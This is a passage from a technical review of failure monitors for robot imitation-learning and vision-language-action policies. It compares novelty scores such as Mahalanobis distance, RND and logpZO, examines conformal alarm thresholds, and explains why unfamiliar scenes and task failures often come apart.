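Mahalanobis distance describes the whole reference set by one centre and one ellipse, so it can miss gaps between groups of successful runs. Suppose half the successful runs pass an obstacle on the left, with embeddings near (−3, 0), and half pass it on the right, with embeddings near (3, 0). The average is (0, 0), so an embedding there gets the lowest possible score, even though no successful run came near it and the robot may be heading for the obstacle. Its nearest-neighbour score would be about 3.

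### The version in VLA-FAIL

VLA-FAIL, which Seligmann and colleagues published in June 2026, applies the Mahalanobis distance to the last layer of a VLA. This layer produces one vector, called a token, for each future action in the chunk, and a simple linear map turns each token into an action. VLA-FAIL computes a separate average μₖ and covariance matrix Σₖ for each position k in the chunk. The score is the largest squared distance at any position:

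s(o) = maxₖ (fₖ(o) − μₖ)ᵀ (Σₖ + λI)⁻¹ (fₖ(o) − μₖ)

Here fₖ(o) is the token at position k for observation o, and I is the identity matrix. The reference data are the demonstrations used to fine-tune the VLA.

Seligmann and colleagues suggest that separate statistics help because predicting an action far ahead requires different features from predicting the next one. They measured the improvement by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all detection rates and has a maximum of 1. Separate statistics raised this area from 0.67 to 1.00 for X-VLA, a 0.9-billion-parameter model, on a kitchen task, but only from 0.70 to 0.73 for π0.5 on a task with blocks.

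A flow-matching policy generates actions from random noise, so its last-layer features, unlike those from the image encoder, depend on the noise as well as the observation. The same scene can therefore give different embeddings. To prevent this, Seligmann and colleagues draw one noise sample and use it for every reference embedding and every later observation. They read the features at the first step of action generation, where any sample of pure noise is a normal input. This requires one extra pass through the action network, which can run while the policy generates the real actions.

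Holding the noise fixed made a large difference to RND as well as to the Mahalanobis distance. Training RND on π0.5 features from random noise and all generation steps instead lowered its area under the precision–recall curve from 0.73 to 0.49. But detection can also suffer if the fixed noise sample happens to be a poor one. On the kitchen task with π0.5, the Mahalanobis score averaged 0.62 over three seeds, each with its own noise sample, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.82.

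### FAIL-Detect's comparison of nine scores

The broadest comparison of scores on single-task policies is still the one Xu and colleagues made for FAIL-Detect in 2025. Six of their nine scores, including logpZO and RND, require training a network. The other three are PCA-kmeans, a measure of the planned motion's smoothness, and STAC, which checks whether successive action chunks agree. The four simulated tasks involved a square nut, a drinks can, a hanging tool and a hammer that one arm passes to another. The real-robot tasks were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The main simulated tests used 1,000 rollouts per task in normal conditions and 2,000 with a displaced camera, and the real tests used 50 or fewer per setting.

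| Score | Simulation: in top three (of 16) | Simulation: first | Real robots: in top three (of 12) | Real robots: first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 | 9 or 10 | 9 | 7 |
| RND | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| STAC | 9 | 4 | Too slow to run | – |
| PCA-kmeans | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

The paper reports both 9 and 10 as the number of times logpZO ranked first. One of the nine scores picked at random would rank in the top three in about 5 of 16 comparisons, so logpZO and RND did well in simulation and PCA-kmeans did badly. logpZO was also among the three quickest to detect failures in 7 of 8 simulated settings, and RND in 3.

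These counts overstate how firm logpZO's lead is. The 16 comparisons cover only eight settings, each scored by balanced accuracy and by weighted accuracy, which weights the TPR by the share of rollouts that succeed and the TNR by the share that fail. The policy moved the can successfully in 98% of normal rollouts, so a monitor that flagged every one of those rollouts would have a weighted accuracy of 0.98. Xu and colleagues report that logpZO's advantage was particularly in weighted accuracy, while RND balanced failures and successes better.

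The tests on real robots have too few failures for fine distinctions. In one spill-cleaning setting, 18 of 20 rollouts succeeded, so the TPR could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. PCA-kmeans also looks much better on real robots than in simulation, placing in the top three 7 times out of 12.

The learned scores that Xu and colleagues tested sometimes relied more on the gripper's state than on the camera images, so good results do not show that the monitors respond to the images. The gripper's state can be a good clue in these tasks, because a robot that has dropped the nut often closes its gripper on nothing, but it would be a poor clue in a task such as pushing a chair.

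### Why the rankings differ

Later comparisons add nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores and use VLAs instead of small policies. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five scores on OpenVLA, which outputs actions as discrete tokens. Like Gu and colleagues, they let the scores use failed rollouts. Where the table shows two values, the first is for tasks that supplied reference data and the second for new tasks.

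| Score | Römer and colleagues, balanced accuracy | Gu and colleagues, AUROC | Park and colleagues, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.49 |
| RND | 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.53 / 0.51 |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.55 |
| Mahalanobis | – | 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.51 |
| Cosine nearest neighbours | – | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.64 |

On average, PCA-kmeans is weak and logpZO does somewhat better than RND, but the order changes from task to task. In the tests by Römer and colleagues, PCA-kmeans was the best of the three on stacking, RND on folding the rope, and logpZO on pushing the chair, where it reached 0.92.

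The choice of features seems to matter more than the choice of distance. Seligmann and colleagues ran RND, logpZO and the Mahalanobis distance on the same last-layer features, with the same reference data, on six real tasks. The average areas under the precision–recall curve were 0.92, 0.90 and 0.91 with X-VLA, and 0.73, 0.76 and 0.72 with π0.5. The methods differed by at most 0.04 with either policy, far less than the 0.24 drop for RND when the features came from random noise.

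Seligmann and colleagues recommend the Mahalanobis distance because neither RND nor logpZO beat it on average in a second measure, which combines precision with detection time. It also needed only 70 minutes of preparation, against 153 for RND and 183 for logpZO. For most tasks they tested the alternatives with only one random seed, so the three methods are best regarded as tied overall. They still differed widely on some individual tasks. With π0.5, logpZO scored 0.88 on the blocks, against 0.73 for the Mahalanobis distance, but 0.61 against 0.77 on a task with a mixer.

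The policy also matters because it determines the features. On new tasks in one benchmark, Gu and colleagues found that RND had an AUROC of 0.47 with OpenVLA, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.82 with π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that, like OpenVLA, outputs tokens.

The methods also differ in their reference data. Seligmann's group, like Xu's, used demonstrations instead of the policy's own rollouts. A policy that moves more slowly or less smoothly than its demonstrators departs from the demonstrations, which raises its score in every run, including successful ones. Using rollouts avoids this mismatch, but there are usually fewer of them.

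When the robot attempts a new task, none of the scores has a close reference for the new embeddings. Gu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of RND and logpZO on new tasks to overfitting to the training tasks, but their figures suggest that the problem is wider. AUROC fell by about 0.09 from old to new tasks for both of these scores, but by 0.13 for the Mahalanobis distance, which involves no trained network. They also accumulated the distance-based scores over time if that improved results on the old tasks, but did not do this for RND or logpZO. This difference may have contributed to the nearest-neighbour scores' lead.

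Finally, some results depend on a threshold. Averaged over the five tasks of Römer and colleagues, PCA-kmeans caught nearly every failure (TPR 0.99) but raised a false alarm in about three out of four successes (TNR 0.24), while logpZO missed almost half the failures (TPR 0.55) but raised far fewer false alarms (TNR 0.84). Part of this difference comes from the settings. Römer's group gave each score whichever type of threshold and length of averaging window produced its best TWA on the test tasks. For PCA-kmeans that was a sensitive threshold that changes over time, and for logpZO it was a less sensitive constant one.

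A sensitive threshold also produces early alarms. PCA-kmeans raised its correct alarms after 9% of the time limit on average, compared with 35% for logpZO. *PREFAIL* (2026) criticises out-of-distribution detectors in general for declaring failure too confidently early in a rollout.

### Feature collapse

All of these scores depend on differences between embeddings. Feature collapse occurs when an encoder maps dissimilar inputs to the same or nearly the same embedding. As with RND, no score computed from the embedding can then distinguish the inputs, however good the reference data and threshold are.

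Imitation learning can cause collapse because it trains the encoder only to help predict the demonstrated actions. Suppose a robot learns to lay bottles on their sides in a crate, and every bottle in the demonstrations has its cap on. Whether the cap is on never helps predict an action, so the encoder may discard that information, and the robot would then lay down an open bottle as if it were closed.

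Partial collapse leaves a small difference that some scores can still detect. Suppose the missing cap shifts one coordinate by 0.01, while other coordinates routinely vary by 1. Euclidean distance barely changes, and PCA would probably drop the coordinate. But if the coordinate's standard deviation in the reference data is only 0.001, the shift is 10 standard deviations, and the squared Mahalanobis distance rises by 100. The constant λ, which stabilizes the formula, can reduce this sensitivity enough to hide the missing cap. With λ = 0.001, the same shift adds only 0.1.

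The choice of layer affects how much information the embedding contains. Seligmann and colleagues point out that the last layer's features accumulate values from all earlier layers, and that the final linear map discards some of these values. Two observations can therefore lead to the same action and still have different last-layer embeddings.

A monitor could use a second encoder trained for another purpose. This would avoid the gaps specific to the policy's encoder, but it could bring back alarms about changes in lighting and background, which the policy's encoder helps prevent.

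Collapse can also affect how a VLA represents the written instruction. Seligmann and colleagues list ignored instructions among the failures that VLA-FAIL can miss. If a VLA's features hardly change with the instruction, a robot told to fetch the blue cup may fetch the red one, as it did in many demonstrations, and every embedding will resemble those from training.

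## Turning a novelty score into an alarm

A novelty monitor produces a new score at every planning cycle, but an operator needs a yes-or-no answer about whether to stop the robot. Engineers have to decide how to combine scores from successive cycles and what threshold the result must cross to trigger the alarm. In the FIPER experiments, changing only the type of threshold raised the share of failures caught from 59% to 91%, but also raised the share of successes flagged from 13% to 35%.

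### Combining scores over time

The simplest monitor compares each new score with the threshold and forgets the earlier ones, as Xu and colleagues do in FAIL-Detect. Römer and colleagues use a sliding window, which adds up the last w scores:

η(t) = s(t) + s(t−1) + … + s(t−w+1)

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) adds up all the scores since the start of the rollout. The paper introduced this running total for STAC, its action-consistency score, because the total responds to scores that are slightly high throughout a rollout or high unusually often. Römer and colleagues prefer a window because policies can often cope with a brief unfamiliar moment, but several in a row are likely to cause compounding errors.

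The three invented rollouts below show how the methods differ.

| Rollout | Scores | Highest single score | Highest sum of three | Running total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, with a hand briefly in front of the camera | 1, 1, 6, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Slow success | 1, fifteen times | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Failure, in which the gripper misses the towel | 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 14 |

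Only the window gives the failure the highest value, and a threshold of 8.5 would trigger the alarm in the fifth cycle. Other methods would do better with other numbers. For example, if the failure were one sharp event, such as a dropped towel, a single score would reveal it sooner.

Römer and colleagues compared their windowed scores with single-step scores and running totals. Single-step scores flagged most of the successful rollouts and gave only slightly earlier warnings. Running totals could improve accuracy, but their alarms came much later. The totals also did far better on tasks in which failed rollouts lasted much longer than successful ones, so they were partly measuring rollout length.

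No single window length suited every score. The length with the best average TWA was 15 cycles for logpZO and 40 for PCA-kmeans, while FIPER's two scores used 25 and 50. Rollouts last at most 38 cycles in the PushT task and 22 in PushChair, so a 50-cycle window never drops a score in those tasks and is equivalent to a running total. FIPER's main results are therefore less clear evidence for short memory than the direct comparison suggests.

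RND on its own did best with a window of one step, even though single-step scores raise many false alarms. This is probably because TWA rewards early detection.

### A constant threshold from successful rollouts

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. Engineers first collect M successful rollouts that they did not use to fit the score. For each one, they record the highest value that the combined score reached. They then choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, sort the M values from smallest to largest, and use the value at rank k as the threshold:

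k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The alarm sounds whenever the score exceeds the threshold.

If a new successful rollout and the M old ones come from the same process and their order carries no information, a condition called exchangeability, the new rollout's highest score is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top M + 1 − k places, so the probability of a false alarm is at most (M + 1 − k)/(M + 1), which the choice of k keeps at or below α. Because each ranked score is the maximum over a whole rollout, the bound covers all the cycles together.

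The table applies the rule to the two calibration sizes in the FIPER experiments, 10 rollouts for real tasks and 50 for simulated ones.

| M | Target α | (M + 1)(1 − α) | Rank k | Threshold | Bound on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.9 | 10 | Largest value | 1/11 = 9.1% |
| 10 | 5% | 10.45 | 11 | None | – |
| 50 | 10% | 45.9 | 46 | Fifth-largest value | 5/51 = 9.8% |
| 50 | 5% | 48.45 | 49 | Second-largest value | 2/51 = 3.9% |
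| 50 | 1% | 50.49 | 51 | None | – |

With 10 rollouts and a 5% target, the rule requires the 11th-smallest of 10 values, which does not exist. No finite threshold meets the bound, so the detector must never raise an alarm. In general, α must be at least 1/(M + 1), so a 5% target needs at least 19 successful rollouts and a 1% target needs at least 99. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used exactly 19 per task with a 5% target, so its threshold was the largest of the 19 values.

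Other experiments fell short of this minimum. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over ten targets from 1% to 10%, but with 10 rollouts, only the 10% target has a valid finite threshold. Agia and colleagues used 10 rollouts and a 5% target for a real robot pushing a chair. Their threshold cannot have followed the rule above, because the alarm sounded.

This is easy to overlook because software will return a 95th percentile for any list of numbers. For 10 values, the usual method gives a number between the two largest, which guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays below 2/11, or about 18%. The monitor in *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a percentile without the correction for sample size, so the paper treats the monitor's error level as approximate.

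Even a valid threshold can give more false alarms than intended, because the bound is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, as Agia points out, and may not hold for the one they have. With 19 rollouts and a 5% target, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% if all 19 values fall below the level that a tenth of successes exceed. The probability of this is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%, so roughly one team in seven would get at least twice the false alarms it had planned for. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes one way to depend less on a particular selection, by averaging thresholds set on 32 random halves of the calibration data.

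### Thresholds that change during the rollout

Novelty scores usually vary over a rollout, even a successful one. A constant threshold has to be above the normal peak, so it can miss a score that is unusual for an early phase, when scores are normally low. A conformal band avoids this by varying the threshold over time to follow the typical scores of successful rollouts. The method comes from work on predicting whole curves, including *The Importance of Being a Band* (2021).

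Engineers split the calibration rollouts into two groups. From the first group, they compute the average score μ(t) at each cycle. For each rollout in the second group, they find the largest amount by which its score ever rises above that average. They then choose a high quantile h of these amounts, and the threshold becomes

γ(t) = μ(t) + h

Suppose h is 3, and the average score is 2 while the arm approaches a towel and 6 while the gripper covers part of it. The threshold is 5 during the approach and 9 during the grip. A score of 7 during the approach triggers the alarm, but it would not with a constant threshold of about 9. Engineers can also make the margin wider in some phases than in others. According to *The Importance of Being a Band*, the guarantee holds whichever pattern they choose, and the choice affects only the size of the band.

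Splitting the data makes small calibration sets even smaller. Park and colleagues use 30% of the rollouts to compute the average and 70% to set the margin. With ten rollouts, that leaves seven for the margin, and the lowest target seven can support is 1/8, or 12.5%. Xu and colleagues had between 12 and 23 rollouts for the margin in their real-robot tests. Their 5% target requires at least 19, and five of the eight calibrations they list had fewer. They also found that changing the target had little effect on real robots, because with so few rollouts the quantile often stayed the same.

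Römer and colleagues also tried a simpler per-timestep threshold. In the version they describe in detail, it is the average score at each cycle plus a multiple of the standard deviation σ(t):

γ(t) = μ(t) + c · σ(t)

For a 5% target, c is 1.64. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this limits false alarms to 5% at each cycle, but not over a whole rollout. Rollouts in the block-sorting task last 47 cycles on average. If the cycles were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁷, or 91%. The real figure is lower because neighbouring scores are similar, especially when each is a sum over a long window. This probably explains why the per-timestep threshold worked best with windows of 25 to 50 cycles, while the scores that did best with a constant threshold used windows of 1 to 15.

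The table shows how the three thresholds performed in the full FIPER monitor, which combines RND with an action-based score. Detection time is averaged over correctly flagged failures and expressed as a fraction of the time limit.

| Threshold | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Detection time | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant conformal | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Conformal band | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
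| Per-timestep | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

FIPER's main results use the per-timestep threshold because it had the highest TWA. The conformal bound does not apply to this threshold, which flagged 35% of successes although the target false-alarm rates were between 1% and 10%. The conformal band had the same balanced accuracy and fewer than half as many false alarms, but it missed three times as many failures and detected the others later.

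Even the two conformal thresholds flagged 13% and 16% of successes, more than the highest target. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not cover altered scenes, which made up most of the test, and that training RND and calibrating on the same rollouts breaks a condition of the bound.

The right balance depends on the job. Römer and colleagues suggest that a surgical robot may need early warnings even if that means more false alarms. In a warehouse, a misplaced object is often harmless, but a person has to check every alarm.

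Both kinds of changing threshold assume that successful rollouts follow a similar schedule. If the robot grasps an object only on its second attempt, the monitor compares the robot's scores with those of rollouts that had already moved on to the next step. Few calibration examples may also remain late in a rollout, since most successful rollouts have finished by then. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) uses a constant threshold because a changed scene can alter the robot's pace.

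Direct comparisons of constant thresholds and conformal bands give mixed results. When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a conformal band instead of its constant threshold, alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings, but weighted accuracy improved in only five. In the task with a square nut, the average alarm moved from step 352 to step 119, where a typical success ends at step 151. For RND, Huang and colleagues found almost no difference. With a fixed camera, RND caught 25% of failures using the constant threshold and 28% using a band. With a wrist camera, it caught 42% using the constant threshold and 43% using a band.

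### What the guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee is that, for a new successful rollout drawn from the same distribution as the calibration rollouts, the probability of the alarm sounding at some point is at most α, averaged over calibration sets. It does not guarantee that the alarm will sound when a rollout fails, or that it will stay silent when conditions are new but harmless.

A conformal threshold limits false alarms however poor the score is. Suppose a monitor scores each rollout with a random number. A threshold with a 5% target would limit false alarms to about 5% of successes, but it would also catch only about 5% of failures, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

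The tests by Huang and colleagues come close to the conditions that the guarantee requires. Their robot performed four surgical training tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back synthetic tissue, and the test successes came from unaltered scenes. RND flagged only one of 80 successes from the fixed camera and two from the wrist camera, but it detected only 25% and 42% of the 320 failures. Choosing the thresholds afterwards, to allow 5% false alarms on the test rollouts themselves, would have raised detection only to 49% and 58%.

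Unfamiliar successes can cause the opposite problem, false alarms. Agia and colleagues tested several monitors on a simulated task in which two robots close the lids of a box. They calibrated each monitor on 50 successes, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. A score based on distance in the policy's own embeddings flagged 2% of successes with familiar boxes. When they changed the box's size, the policy still succeeded in 41% of trials, but this monitor flagged every trial, whether it succeeded or failed. They note that limiting false alarms on unfamiliar successes is impossible without either assumptions about the unfamiliar scenes or failure data for calibration.

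The calibration distribution can also shift gradually. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior as causes, and recommends recalibrating monitors during long deployments.

The calibration data also determines what counts as normal. Agia and colleagues tried calibrating on the policy's training demonstrations to avoid collecting new rollouts, but this caused many more false alarms. They attribute this to the policy reaching states that the demonstrations do not cover. The mismatch is not always large. Huang and colleagues' detector gave successful rollouts slightly lower median scores than held-out demonstrations in the surgical tasks.

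### Thresholds in new scenes

Engineers often calibrate a monitor in familiar scenes and then use it in others. Lee and Har did this with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with altered scenes. For each group of tasks, they set constant thresholds from 50 successful runs in the original scenes, then applied them unchanged to 12 altered versions. RND's balanced accuracy averaged 0.63 and was within 0.02 of chance in three versions.

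Some of the errors came from the threshold, not the score. In one version with altered surroundings, PCA-kmeans had an AUROC of 0.95 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.68, because the old threshold was wrong for the new scores.

A transferred threshold can also work well. Lee and Har calibrated on a real robot putting a green cup into a box, then tested with a black cup. RND was the best of five monitors, with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 over 50 rollouts. They suggest that novelty may be a better sign of failure in a constrained, single-task setting. But the test covers only one change of colour.

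Xu and colleagues had much worse results with real towels. In one test, the robot had to fold the crumpled towel with the spatula beside it. In another, it had to wipe up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. With thresholds from familiar runs, most of the scores they tested did poorly, in some cases flagging nearly every successful rollout. Inability to do the tasks doesn't fully explain this, since the robot still folded the crumpled towel in 58% of 50 attempts. In simulation, by contrast, thresholds from normal runs still worked after the camera had suddenly moved upwards.

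As a remedy, Xu and colleagues calibrated a separate threshold for each setting, using successful runs with the crumpled or green towel, which generally improved the results. The alarm then responds to departures from a normal crumpled-towel run, which is closer to what an operator wants to know. But calibration uses a lot of data. Of the 29 successes with the crumpled towel, 17 went into calibration, leaving only 12 for testing. The method suits changes that engineers know about, such as a new supply of towels, but it cannot help the first time a robot meets an unexpected scene, because nobody has yet collected successes there.

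*SAFECAST* (2026) describes a broader approach for monitors that learn from outcomes, in which both training and calibration include deliberately altered scenes. This improved detection under distribution shift, but engineers still have to anticipate which kinds of change matter.

Xu and colleagues also question whether all of these alarms were false, because the robot often moved slowly or jerkily when it succeeded in the unfamiliar scenes. They suggest that such rollouts should perhaps count as failures. This is reasonable for some uses, since a robot that jerks near people may need to stop even if it would go on to fold the towel. Agia and colleagues made a similar judgement when they removed jerky successes from their calibration data by hand, but they did so before testing. Relabelling successes after the monitor has flagged them would count its false alarms as correct. A fairer test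 would have people grade the speed and smoothness of every rollout, including those in familiar scenes, without knowing the monitor's scores.

Poor movement is also unlikely to explain all the alarms. A robot that is merely slow can trigger an alarm, because a conformal band compares it with calibration runs that are further along in the task. Scores such as logpZO and PCA-kmeans depend only on observations, and the spatula or the green towel is visible in the first image, before the robot has moved. In the box-closing test, the distance in the policy's embeddings triggered an alarm after 1.6 seconds on average in failed rollouts with altered boxes, compared with about 14 seconds for STAC. The embedding distance was probably responding to the box itself rather than to how the robots moved.

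## Why unfamiliar observations and failures come apart

A novelty score depends on the observation and the reference data. Whether the robot fails also depends on the action the policy chooses, how objects respond and what the task requires. A success and a failure can therefore start from the same observation, with the same score.

To see how, we can add a rule for actions to the two-coordinate RND example. In that example, z2 is 0 in every reference embedding. The embedding (0.5, 0) has a score of 0, and (0.5, 1) has a score of 2. Suppose z2 is 1 when a spatula lies on the table, and the action a is how many centimetres the gripper pulls a towel. In the demonstrations, a was always 3·z1. Policies A and B use the same encoder, but A has learned a = 3·z1 and B has learned a = 3·z1 + z2.

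| Situation | Embedding | RND score | Right action | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towel alone | (0.5, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5, right | 1.5, right |
| Spatula off to one side | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5, right | 2.5, wrong |
| Spatula in the way | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5, wrong | 2.5, right |
| Towel alone, but damp and heavy | (0.5, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1.5, wrong | 1.5, wrong |

Both policies reproduce the demonstrations perfectly, because z2 was always 0 in them. Training leaves the weight on z2 at its initial value, so the robot's reaction to a spatula depends on chance. The score of 2 is a correct sign that the demonstrations do not determine the action at (0.5, 1), but it is the same whether the policy's action is right or wrong. In the last row, the camera image does not show that the towel is damp, so the score stays at 0 while both policies fail.

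The same change can also reduce one real policy's success much more than another's. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares policies on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with seven kinds of alteration. With changed lighting, OpenVLA succeeded in 8.1% of rollouts and π0 in 79.6%. The gap was smaller in the original scenes, where OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5% and π0 in 94.2%. Training π0 with a different objective raised its success with changed cameras from 15.8% to 61.7%, while its success in the original scenes stayed at 94%.

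A score computed from embeddings depends partly on the policy, since the encoder is part of it. But the score leaves out everything between the embedding and the action, which is where policies A and B differ.

### How a robot succeeds in an unfamiliar scene

The simplest reason an unfamiliar observation may not lead to failure is that what changed is irrelevant to the task. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) gives the examples of a fly landing on the table and an object shifting slightly in the background. The right action stays the same, so the robot succeeds if its policy does not react to the change.

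A policy can ignore a change in the observation either in the encoder or in later layers. If the encoder discards the change, the embedding still resembles the training data and the monitor raises no alarm. If the encoder keeps the change and later layers ignore it, as in policy A, the score rises although the action is right, which can cause a false alarm. The second case is probably common in VLAs, because pretraining on images and text leads them to represent many things that a particular robot task never requires.

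A policy can also recover from a bad first reaction, because each new image shows the result of its last action. Suppose the gripper is 10 cm from a towel, and unusual lighting makes every movement cover only 80% of the remaining distance. The gap shrinks to 2 cm, then 0.4 cm, then less than 1 mm. The robot reaches the towel slightly late, even though the monitor may have raised an alarm over the lighting throughout.

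Feedback does not correct every error. If someone moves the camera so that the towel appears 2 cm to the left of where it is, the robot may steer to the wrong place in every cycle because each new image has the same offset. This may be one reason camera changes are so harmful in tests. Goyal found that replanning did not consistently shrink injected errors, so a robot may not recover even when its images are accurate.

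In one *VLA-Scope* rollout under altered lighting, the robot paused briefly while grasping an object, then recovered, secured it, and finished the task at step 103. At step 60, the system's failure predictor had estimated the risk of failure at 52%.

### How a robot fails in a familiar scene

Manipulation often requires more precision than the images provide. OpenVLA receives images of 224 by 224 pixels. If such an image covers a table one metre wide, each pixel spans about 4.5 mm, so gripping a towel's corner and closing just short of it may differ by a single pixel. The embedding of the failed grasp can then lie well within the normal variation among successful grasps.

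In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) studied such failures with a robot arm that picked up a piece of candy or moved it to a bowl. Without their safety system, the policies succeeded in about a fifth to a quarter of attempts. The gripper approached at the wrong angle, closed in the wrong place or took the wrong piece, and sometimes the arm went off course after a good grasp. The objects had been moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30° from their positions in the demonstrations, so it is debatable whether these failures were within the training distribution, as Ahmed and Begum describe them.

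They also tested whether disagreement among five policies trained from different random seeds would reveal the failures. Its AUROC was 0.525, barely above chance, because the policies tended to agree on the same wrong action. This suggests that RND may also miss such failures, since its score is equivalent to ensemble disagreement in the limit of infinitely wide networks. Where the demonstrations determine the action, the members of an ensemble agree, even if the action they have all learned is slightly wrong.

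Some causes of failure are invisible when they occur. *VLA-Scope* reports that a policy may make lifting or carrying motions as if it held an object securely when it does not. If the gripper's fingers hide the object, a loose grip and a firm one produce the same image. The images differ only when the arm rises and the object stays behind, after the grasp has failed.

Failure also depends on chance. A diffusion or flow-matching policy draws new random noise for every action chunk, so it can succeed in one rollout and fail in another from the same observation. Suppose it succeeds 60% of the time from a particular embedding. An alarm based on that embedding sounds in all of those rollouts or in none, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 at any threshold. Later embeddings may distinguish the successes from the failures, but only after the rollouts have diverged.

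A robot can also fail by doing nothing. In another *VLA-Scope* rollout, with an altered background, nothing looked obviously wrong at step 60. The robot barely moved between about steps 68 and 180, and it ran out of its 220 actions. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts such a stall as a failure from the point at which someone would need to intervene. Seligmann and colleagues made sure that the robot could complete the task in each of their altered scenes, so standing still was never the right response.

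Stalls are hard for a novelty monitor to detect because a motionless robot receives nearly the same image in every cycle. If the robot stops in a familiar position, its novelty score stays low. A threshold that varies over time helps only if successful rollouts score lower at that stage of the task than the stalled robot does.

### Outcomes in 1,400 altered scenes

*VLA-Scope* (September 2026) reports many successes in unfamiliar conditions. OpenVLA attempted ten simulated tasks from LIBERO-Spatial, a task group in the LIBERO benchmark. Each task was altered in seven ways, with 20 versions of each: background, camera, wording of the instruction, lighting, image noise, object layout and the robot's starting pose. Of the 1,400 rollouts, 751 succeeded and 649 failed. Failure rates ranged from 27.5% for layout changes to 77.5% for camera changes, and every combination of task and type of change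 included both successes and failures.

A perfect shift detector would flag all 1,400 rollouts, but 46% of them failed. As a failure alarm, it would therefore be less accurate than a monitor that never raised an alarm, which would be correct for the 54% that succeeded.

The system detects shift with a classifier applied to embeddings of the first image and the instruction. Its developers trained the classifier on familiar and altered examples from nine tasks and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each task. It flagged 85% of altered inputs and 6% of 500 familiar ones. Its AUROC for telling altered inputs from familiar ones was 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a nearest-neighbour score that used only familiar examples.

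The detector missed 216 altered scenes, and their outcomes show that novelty does carry some information about failure.

| Detector's response | Altered rollouts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,184 | 604 | 51% |
| Not flagged | 216 | 45 | 21% |
| All | 1,400 | 649 | 46% |

In this test, 46% of all rollouts failed, compared with 51% of those the detector flagged and 21% of those it did not, so the absence of an alarm was more informative than an alarm. Camera changes account for only part of the gap between flagged and unflagged rollouts. The detector flagged all 200 rollouts with camera changes, and 155 of them failed, but without them the failure rates would still be 46% for flagged rollouts and 21% for the rest. Layout changes were the least harmful and the hardest to detect, and the detector flagged 61% of them.

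As a failure alarm, this detector would have a TPR of 0.93, a TNR of 0.23 and a balanced accuracy of 0.58 on the altered rollouts. A perfect shift detector would flag every altered rollout and so have a balanced accuracy of 0.5. This detector does better because the altered scenes it misses tend to be ones that OpenVLA can handle.

These percentages depend heavily on which alterations the researchers chose and how severe they were. Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of only 15.6% for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Plus, which has the same seven types of change but covers more tasks. There, an alarm on every altered scene would usually be right. *VLA-Scope* gives outcomes only for altered scenes, so its figures don't measure failures in familiar ones.

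### Adding the failures in familiar scenes

Unfamiliarity is a much better warning of failure when the policy is reliable in familiar conditions. The FIPER experiments include both altered and unaltered scenes. In PushT, learning that a scene was altered should raise an operator's estimate of the probability of failure only from 60% to 71%. In block sorting, it should raise the estimate from 11% to 43%.

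Mahato and Ren (2026) make a similar comparison for a VLA in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They ran OpenVLA 100 times on five LIBERO tasks with normal images and 100 times from the same starting states with a black rectangle covering part of the image. The model succeeded 57 times with normal images and 17 times with the rectangle.

We can calculate from these success rates alone how well a perfect detector of altered scenes would work as a failure alarm. The table compares the calculated performance with what Römer and colleagues measured for RND.

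| Test | Failure rate, unaltered / altered | Perfect shift detector: TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | RND: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 11% / 43% | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Stacking | 40% / 64% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| PushT | 60% / 71% | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA with a covered image | 43% / 83% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.71 | – |

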